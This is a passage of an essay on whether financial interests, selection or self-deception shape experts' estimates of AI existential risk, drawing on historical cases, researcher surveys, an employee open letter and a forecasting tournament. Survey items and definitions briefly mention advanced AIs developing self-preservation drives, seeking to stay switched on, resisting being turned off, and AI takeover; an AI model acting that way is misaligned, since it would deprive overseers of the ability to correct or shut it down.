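That explanation can't account for what Stephan Heres and colleagues found in 2006 when they reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, so the contradiction showed bias even though nobody knew which drug was best. It didn't show whether anyone had been dishonest, because a company can give the rival drug at an unsuitable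 dose or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and its scientists may sincerely think they had good reasons.

### Akerlof and Dickens on comfortable beliefs

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens showed how self-deception about a hazard could benefit an otherwise perfectly rational person. Their model, in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, assumes that people care what they believe, have some control over it (for example, by choosing what to read), and tend to keep a belief once they have it.

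The workers in the model have a dangerous job, and at first there is no safety equipment. Fear is unpleasant and does nothing to protect them, so they are better off believing that the job is safe. Later, equipment that prevents accidents goes on sale. A worker who has persuaded himself that there is no danger won't buy it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A worker faces a 1% chance of an accident that would cost him $100,000, so his expected loss is $1,000. The equipment costs $300, so it is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance above 0.3%. The worker's fear is proportional to the risk he believes in, and believing in the full 1% would feel as bad as losing $3,000. Believing in a risk of 0.3%, just enough to make him buy, would therefore feel as bad as losing $900, but buying the equipment would save him only $700 on average. He is better off believing that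 the job is safe and going without. If believing in the full risk felt only as bad as losing $2,000, the fear needed to make him buy would feel as bad as losing $600, and he would keep enough of it to buy the equipment.

So the model predicts self-deception when a false belief is comfortable and does little harm to the person who holds it. An expert who underestimates a danger to other people may suffer even less from her mistake than the worker does, because other people have the accidents and her opinion alone seldom decides anything. A researcher at an AI company could be in this position if she has a small role in a large project. So could someone who has given up a career to warn about AI, if exaggerating the danger does her little harm.

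But the model shows only that such self-deception could make sense, not that anyone engages in it, and the laboratory evidence that people believe what comforts them is mixed.

### The shuttle *Challenger*

After the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail differed almost as much:

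| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about thirty times lower than NASA's own engineers at Marshall did.

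Flight records offered a check on these numbers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought the rate for well-tested rockets was nearer 1 in 50, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' figure and 0.025% by the managers'. Such a loss was therefore almost 900 times as likely if the engineers were right, which made a single accident very strong evidence against the managers' figure. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

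Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. That the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe was on the flight is some evidence that they were sincere. A manager who privately expected a disaster about once in a hundred flights, and who cared only about NASA's budget, would have had good reason not to put a teacher on board.

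Feynman also described how officials could have misled themselves. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on earlier flights, in one case burning to a third of the depth at which a seal would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong. When cracks appeared in engine turbine blades, the rules gradually changed until only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Feynman wrote that the agency loosened its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", to keep launches on schedule. This fits Kunda's account of people who build a case that would persuade a neutral observer.

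Ignorance is hard to distinguish from self-deception here, because a manager who does not want to hear bad news can avoid asking for it. Selection may also have contributed, if NASA tended to promote people who worried less.

### How bankers bought their own homes

Before American house prices collapsed, bankers sold investors securities made from bundled mortgages, and some called these securities garbage in private emails. Many people concluded that the bankers had expected the crash. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by looking at the homes bankers bought and sold for themselves. A home is usually a large part of its owner's wealth, and employers gain nothing from what their employees pay for homes. Bankers who expected a crash should therefore have sold houses, or at least stopped buying more.

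The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes they had bought and sold. They did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders, and for 400 lawyers outside property law whom they had matched to the bankers by age and location. The analysts were an especially useful comparison because they worked for similar firms, and their incomes had also risen during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. In 2005, when prices were rising fast, there were clear differences:

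| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Bankers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or moved to a dearer one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

This was the most striking year, and by 2006 the groups were much closer. But the bankers showed no clear signs of getting out of the housing market in any year of the boom. Compared with the analysts, they bought most aggressively in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Over the decade, their homes were also worse investments than those of the other two groups. They don't seem to have been knowingly spending temporary bonuses on luxuries, because their homes were at least as expensive relative to their incomes as other people's, although the income data were poor.

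This is good evidence that the typical banker in the sample was not hiding a belief that the whole housing market would crash, but it doesn't show that the bankers trusted every loan they handled. A banker could think a particular bundle of mortgages was bad and still expect national house prices to keep rising. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether the bankers had bet against housing in other ways, though they say such bets were difficult and costly.

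The test is evidence against lying but doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. The bankers may have deceived themselves, or people who were hopeful about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgages. The bankers may also have made an honest mistake, since Cheng and colleagues accept that a rational person with the same information might not have recognised the bubble. Self-deception of the kind Akerlof and Dickens described fits rather badly, because the bankers' belief cost them their own money.

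Private behaviour is a less useful test of sincerity about AI risk than about a financial crash. A banker who expected a crash could protect herself by selling her house, but selling assets wouldn't protect anyone from extinction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% still has a 50% chance of needing a pension, so it makes sense for her to keep saving. It also makes sense for her to take out a thirty-year mortgage, even if that looks hypocritical, because she might not live to repay it. The test works better for narrower claims. If an executive says that his company's AI agents are safe but won't give them access to its own accounts, he probably doesn't believe what he says.

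### Bias and independent measurement

Researchers who have shown that experts erred in the direction of their interests could usually check the experts' opinions against other evidence. Feynman had the record of earlier rocket flights, and Cheng and colleagues knew what had happened to house prices. Reviewers of drug trials could compare one company's results with another's.

The surveys of toxicologists and radiation scientists had no such check. Researchers can't give people a suspected carcinogen to see what happens, and the data on low doses of radiation were inconclusive. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the evidence had become stronger for the theory that even small doses do harm in proportion to their size. If that theory is right, most of the laboratory scientists in the radiation survey were wrong, but so were nearly half of the campaigners. If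 there is a safe threshold, the laboratory scientists were more often right, even though they had the more obvious interest in saying there was one.

Nobody can check estimates of AI risk in this way either. If researchers at AI companies are less worried than researchers at universities, the company researchers may be complacent, the academics may be alarmist, or both groups may be wrong by different amounts.

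## Whether motives predict what people believe about AI risk

In surveys, people employed to work on AI safety are the most worried about existential risk, and there is no clear difference between researchers at AI companies and those at universities. If pay determined what people believe about AI, safety researchers would be the most worried, as they are, but company researchers would be calmer than university researchers.

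The estimates of well-known people don't follow their financial interests either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk at around 20% and that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, although both head AI companies. LeCun also founded an AI company, AMI Labs, and he thinks doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Knowing that someone owns an AI company doesn't help us predict what they will say about the risk, even if Musk and Amodei profit from alarm and LeCun from calm.

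### Severin Field's survey

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the statements mention AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for seven of them:

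| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
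| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups were tiny, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since every average is a whole number of sevenths for the first group and of fourteenths for the second. The gap on whether the risks are overstated is so wide that even seven people are enough to show that safety researchers think differently about it. But the results don't show that industry differs from academia, because chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 between groups of this size.

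The gaps between industry and academia don't run in a consistent direction. People in industry were a little more inclined than academics to think that the risks are overstated and that AIs will be mere tools. But they were less inclined to think that AGI is too distant to worry about, or that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. They also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, which would be surprising if their salaries made them resent it.

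The large gap between safety researchers and everyone else has at least three possible explanations. A safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger, so she may have a motive for believing in it. She may instead have taken the job because she was already worried, which would be a selection effect. Or she may have learned things about AI that most machine-learning researchers never study. All three explanations fit the figures in the table equally well. Separating them would require asking people about the risk before they choose a career and again several years later. Field asked them only once, apart from a short reading test.

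He favours the third explanation. Respondents also said how well they knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

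That may be true of some sceptics, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, much as people who were keen on technology were the first to hear about nanotechnology. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue, on equally weak evidence, that concern comes from not knowing how AI works.

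The survey included one small experiment on this. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. If scepticism came mainly from never having heard the argument, we would expect a good summary of it to raise concern more. But people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading, and only 87 people, divided among the four texts, reached the questions that followed.

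Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would work, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution. This resembles the division between design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews. These opinions could follow from how someone pictures AI, without any motive, or from a wish to build AGI soon, and the correlations don't distinguish the two explanations. The clusters were not complete opposites, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

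### A larger comparison of companies and universities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample. In the summer of 2024, the team invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers to answer a questionnaire, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Nearly a thousand replies came from people in industry or government, and the rest from people in universities and research organisations.

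When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. Responsible AI UK's summary of the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the share naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. With this many respondents, the survey would probably have detected a large gap. But the question measures concern only roughly, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

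Company researchers did differ from university researchers in some ways, and only some of the differences suit their employers:

- They were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.
- Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers.
- More of them named hype, by 7% to 4%.
- More of them named the loss of jobs, by 9% to 7%.

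A company that sells AI would presumably prefer its staff not to worry that people exaggerate what AI can do. Perhaps company researchers mention hype more often because they see the gap between the advertising and the product.

Researchers' beliefs about AI predicted their concern better than where they worked. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so a general dislike of the technology can't explain their concern. Some researchers could still be motivated to believe that AGI is inevitable, for example because their work would otherwise be pointless, but the survey did not measure this.

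### Predicting AI in time to be saved by it

Few psychological explanations of beliefs about AI are precise enough to check against data. One exception is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed in 2007 and named partly after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to this law, people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just before their own deaths because they hope the technology will save them. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, repeats the story that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each date supposedly fell around the year the predictor would turn seventy, but the data no longer exist.

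Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on published predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. If the law were true, most of the predicted dates should have been close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about a sixth would have fallen that close by chance. There may be a slight excess, but the law does not describe how most people make predictions.

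AI Impacts also checked whether older people in the same collection predicted AI much sooner, as they should if people hope it will arrive just within their lifetimes. Someone with that hope should give a date about fifty years away at the age of thirty, and about ten years away at seventy. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking about dates. It is weak evidence about other kinds, because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas copying a mind might. It is even weaker evidence about estimates of existential risk. The wishful thinking the law describes would apply only to people who expect AI to be good for them, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to hope it arrives late. AI Impacts suggested a more direct test, checking whether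 people who think AI will benefit society also expect it sooner.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away. The suggested motive is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work important but too distant for anyone to prove him wrong during his career. However, an honest researcher who has no idea might also say "twenty years", because it is a round number that sounds neither rash nor timid.

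Armstrong and Sotala's paper is better known for concluding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake doesn't affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have wanted their projects to succeed soon, or may have chosen them because they already thought success was near.

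Expected dates have since become much earlier. In surveys from the early 2020s that Field cites, the median researcher expected human-level AI around 2060. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 25%, the median date for AI that could do over 90% of the work roles of 2025 was 2033. The surveys covered different groups and used different definitions, so the shift in opinion may be smaller than it looks. But a thirty-year-old who gives a date of 2033 expects AI more than forty years before her death, whereas the Maes-Garreau law predicts that she would choose a date shortly before it.

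### Who joins, who stays away and who answers

To see how large a gap selection can produce, suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 are worried about extinction. Half of the other 700 take jobs at AI companies, but only a third of the worried ones do, because the rest don't want to help build something so dangerous. The companies then employ 350 unworried researchers and 100 worried ones, so 22% of their researchers are worried, compared with 36% of the 550 who work elsewhere. A critic who saw only those two percentages could easily conclude that salaries had made people complacent.

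The same process can work in the opposite direction. A company known for taking the danger seriously will attract worried applicants, and Anthropic has presented itself that way for years. So if its researchers are more alarmed than academics, that wouldn't show that working closely with the most powerful models makes people afraid. When a worried researcher resigns in protest, though, the average concern of those who remain falls slightly.

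Concern about the danger is a large part of why people enter AI safety, so safety researchers' agreement that it is real is limited evidence, much as theologians' agreement is limited evidence that God exists. A change of mind would be more informative, whether it came from someone who had spent years making AI more capable without much concern and then became alarmed, or from a safety researcher who came to think the danger was small. We should expect to hear more about the first than the second, because a researcher who says there is nothing to worry about is unlikely to make the news.

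Selection also affects who answers surveys. The researchers who run the largest forecasting survey of AI experts invited about 20,000 people in 2023, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the point of view of people worried about existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how concerned the field is. Field acknowledged that his own survey could have this problem. But people who find the subject upsetting might avoid such surveys too, and nobody knows how many people decline for either reason.

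The people who write about AI risk are an even less typical group. Suppose some residents of a town believe its water is poisoned. They will hold meetings, print leaflets, raise money and prepare answers to objections, as they should if they might be right. Most of their neighbours who think the water is fine will drink it without arguing that it is safe. A newcomer would find a well-organised case for the poison and hardly any case against it, whether or not the water was safe.

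Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years arguing about it, and donors who agree will pay for the work. Someone who finds the argument unconvincing usually moves on to other things. The sceptics who do write at length often have another reason, such as disliking the people involved, opposing them politically, or enjoying the argument. Their writing is therefore likely to be angrier and less thorough than writing that argues for concern, even if they are right. This hostility only explains why these particular sceptics bothered to write, but a reader who notices it may suspect that it is the source of scepticism in general.

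This imbalance can shrink or reverse once a warning threatens someone's income. Fossil fuel companies funded and organised climate sceptics when governments began to consider limits on emissions. If laws to slow AI came close to passing, we should expect better-funded arguments that the danger is small, but the funding would not show that those arguments were wrong.

### Warnings from inside the companies

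The surveys so far have relied on statements that people could make without harming their own interests. A statement against the speaker's interests is harder to explain by motive, and employees of AI companies seem to have made several. On 28 July 2026 they published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They cited a real risk that AI's abilities would grow too fast for anyone to understand or control.

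A copy of the list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* that day contains 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relayed slightly later counts and compared them with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
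|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI lab DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

A slowdown could cost all of these people money, since their pay and any shares they hold depend on AI's success. But the letter is weaker evidence of their beliefs than its length suggests. It does not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The signatories' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks that many fewer people would have signed it if it had included explicit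 language about existential risk or stopping.

Signing did not always mean defying an employer, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The differences in the table could reflect how concerned each company's staff are, how safe they felt signing, or how many of their colleagues asked them to. About 96% of the staff counted did not sign, and some of them may never have seen the letter.

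A sceptic can go further and say that the letter served the companies. Ng's remark that danger can excite investors would apply, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A universal slowdown would also suit whoever was ahead when it began, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. Even a frank statement about extinction is useful to a company about to sell shares, because investors will find it harder to sue over a risk it warned them about.

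This reply explains a company's endorsement better than it explains a resignation. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, signed the letter in July and left Anthropic about six weeks later. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to consider what they were contributing to. He gave up a job at a company about to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, though he may have kept shares he had already earned. His accusation seems unlikely to have helped Anthropic sell shares.

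It did bring Coxon attention. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But he could hardly have counted on an audience that size, so the attention is weak evidence for Ng's view that people raise the alarm for publicity. People also leave companies for several reasons at once. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a wave of warnings and departures that February, including that of an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry.

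Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, this counts against the money explanation, because senior staff usually own more shares. But it is one man's impression, and selection could explain it if the earliest employees joined because of the danger and have since been promoted.

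Hubinger's and Marks's remarks also suggest that speaking out had become less risky, at least at Anthropic. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. An employee's silence under such an agreement is poor evidence that he is calm. An employee whose chief executive warns of catastrophe risks less by giving a warning of his own, so we learn less from it about what he would say if he could lose his job for speaking.

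## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and what happened when they argued

Someone who can't check the arguments about AI for herself still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other
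- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the unbiased one. That rarely helps with AI, because she can find possible motives in both camps but little evidence of how strongly they affect anyone's judgment. He worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, since the experts who share it will also vouch for each other. A research community might, for example, habitually overstate its results to outsiders to attract funding.

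### Arguments, numbers and prizes

When LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, most listeners can't tell whose premises are true, but they can notice if one man answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman called this dialectical superiority, and he thought it was some evidence of greater expertise even for a listener who can't judge the answers. He warned that a quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker is practiced at debating.

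People concerned about AI risk have had more of that practice, because most people who find their case unconvincing don't stay to argue. So they would probably have more answers ready even if they were wrong. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about debates in general. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

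Counting experts has a different problem, which Goldman set out with Bayes' rule. Suppose a novice gives even odds on a catastrophe, and an expert is twice as likely to predict one if it is coming as if it isn't. Her prediction raises the odds to 2 to 1. A second expert who is just as reliable and has studied the evidence separately would raise them to 4 to 1. But if the second expert copies the first 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. A thousand people like him would add nothing either. Someone who checked the first expert's reasons, and would have dissented if he had found a flaw, does add something.

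A hundred safety researchers who learned the argument from the same few writers may therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions, and the same may be true of a hundred machine-learning researchers who dismiss it because their supervisors did. Levy doubts that outsiders can correct for this, because scientists rightly rely on each other for almost everything, and only someone who knows a field well can tell when they do so too much.

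Prizes don't establish who is an expert on AI risk either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award but disagree about the risk, and they won it for building neural networks, not for predicting their effects on the world.

### Whose field is it?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and concluded that it didn't work. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne opens *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) with this example. The paper is about experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. Ballantyne thinks competence requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, so a trespasser lacks at least one of these.

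Trespassing is easy to recognise when a chemist prescribes vitamins, but harder when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is a very hybridized one. A machine-learning researcher may know how training shapes a system's behaviour, but she probably knows less about how quickly factories adopt new machines, how governments respond to emergencies, or how hard it would be to kill everyone with a virus. Safety researchers have thought about more of these questions, but most aren't virologists or economists either. Superforecasters know how to turn scattered evidence into a probability, though many know little about AI.

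Ballantyne examined three defences a trespasser might offer, and people use all of them in the AI dispute. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to teach. That is a good defence for dismissing astrology, but a person needs to know a field fairly well before dismissing it, and many machine-learning researchers have never heard of some of the basic ideas in AI safety. Another is that one's own evidence is conclusive, which Ballantyne thinks is hard to believe while informed people still disagree.

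The remaining defence is that skills carry over from one field to another, and superforecasters depend on it most. Ballantyne reviewed experiments on when this happens. In one, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But skills often fail to carry over when the setting changes more. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper at school. A forecaster who has done well on elections and wars over the next year or two may or may not do well on a new technology over eighty years. Ballantyne would test this by looking at her record in the new field.

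He recommends that trespassers learn the other field, work with people who know it, or become less confident. It isn't obvious what becoming less confident would mean for a sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance. She is very sure that it won't happen, so it might mean raising her estimate. But she could reply that anyone should start at 0.1% for an event that has never happened, and that it takes expertise to justify going higher.

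The economics blogger Noah Smith replied to Ballantyne in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to draw the boundaries of a field and calling people who claim expertise they don't have "squatters". In the debate about AI risk, where we draw the boundary determines who counts as a trespasser, but it doesn't settle who is right. If the experts are people who work on AI safety, nearly all of them are worried, and LeCun and Pinker are trespassing. If they are people who build AI systems, opinion is much more mixed and many safety researchers are the outsiders.

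Holden Karnofsky decided that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. He ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and has funded much of the research on AI safety. In a 2016 piece for the foundation, he wrote that he had once assumed the relevant experts had strong reasons for not worrying and just weren't bothering to reply. He changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

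Karnofsky argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when AI will transform the world. The question draws on neuroscience, economics, history and probability as well as AI, and he thought it was closer to forecasting an election than to academic political science. He compared relying only on people who build AI to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI developers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from predicting its effects.

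Karnofsky sympathized somewhat with readers who wanted to wait for a mature field to reach a consensus. He agreed that the people discussing the subject were few, alike and insular. But he thought that waiting could take too long, and that a person who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it can never be among the first to accept a true one. This is a fair reason to investigate an idea and perhaps to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that the idea is true, because it applies equally well to false ideas.

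His change of mind also removed an argument against concern. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, recount that in 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people who "ought to know better" than he did had endorsed its mission. The lack of endorsements means much less if there are no experts to give them. He may well have been right about this, but a critic could fairly ask whether he would have accepted the same reasoning from an organisation he disliked.

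The field has grown, partly because his foundation funded it. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $14 million to the institute he had turned down. The grants came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Some people entered the field for moral rather than technical reasons. One computer science student told Taillandier's team that the arguments about AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, and that thinking about the value of future people had persuaded him to work on it. This doesn't make safety researchers ignorant, but a foundation that was already worried helped decide who became an expert, so the field's agreement is not an independent check on the foundation's view.

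Levy thinks that a novice who weighs up experts in this way is trespassing too, because she needs specialist knowledge she lacks to judge whether a field is insular or whether forecasting skill carries over to AI. He says that in practice people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, and that Goldman's criteria work only for those who trusted the right sources to begin with. A novice has much less to start from on AI risk than on climate change, where she can start with scientific institutions that have a long record.

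### The tournament and the eight-week argument

A novice who can't pick the right experts might hope that the experts will settle the question by arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. From June to October 2022 it brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts about threats to humanity, discussed them in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade. The AI specialists gave AI a much higher chance of causing human extinction this century than the superforecasters did. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

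Scott Alexander and other readers suggested an innocent explanation. Many participants had probably never come across the arguments about extinction, and AI was only one subject among a dozen. By the time he wrote, the institute had held a second exercise, on AI alone, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

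The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All the concerned participants were specialists, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also funded the project. There is no sign that it influenced the results, and a funder that wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to choose a design that gave skilled sceptics eight weeks to reply. But the concerned group came largely from one network, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence for their view. The two groups also differed in profession, so it is hard to say whether forecasting experience, knowledge of AI or something else divided them.

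The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. These are the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Measured in odds, both medians shifted by a similar proportion, even though only the concerned group appears to have moved. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end. Argument did not cause all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk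 after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring.

The estimates also cover fewer outcomes than "existential risk" usually does. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people living under AI rule would not count.

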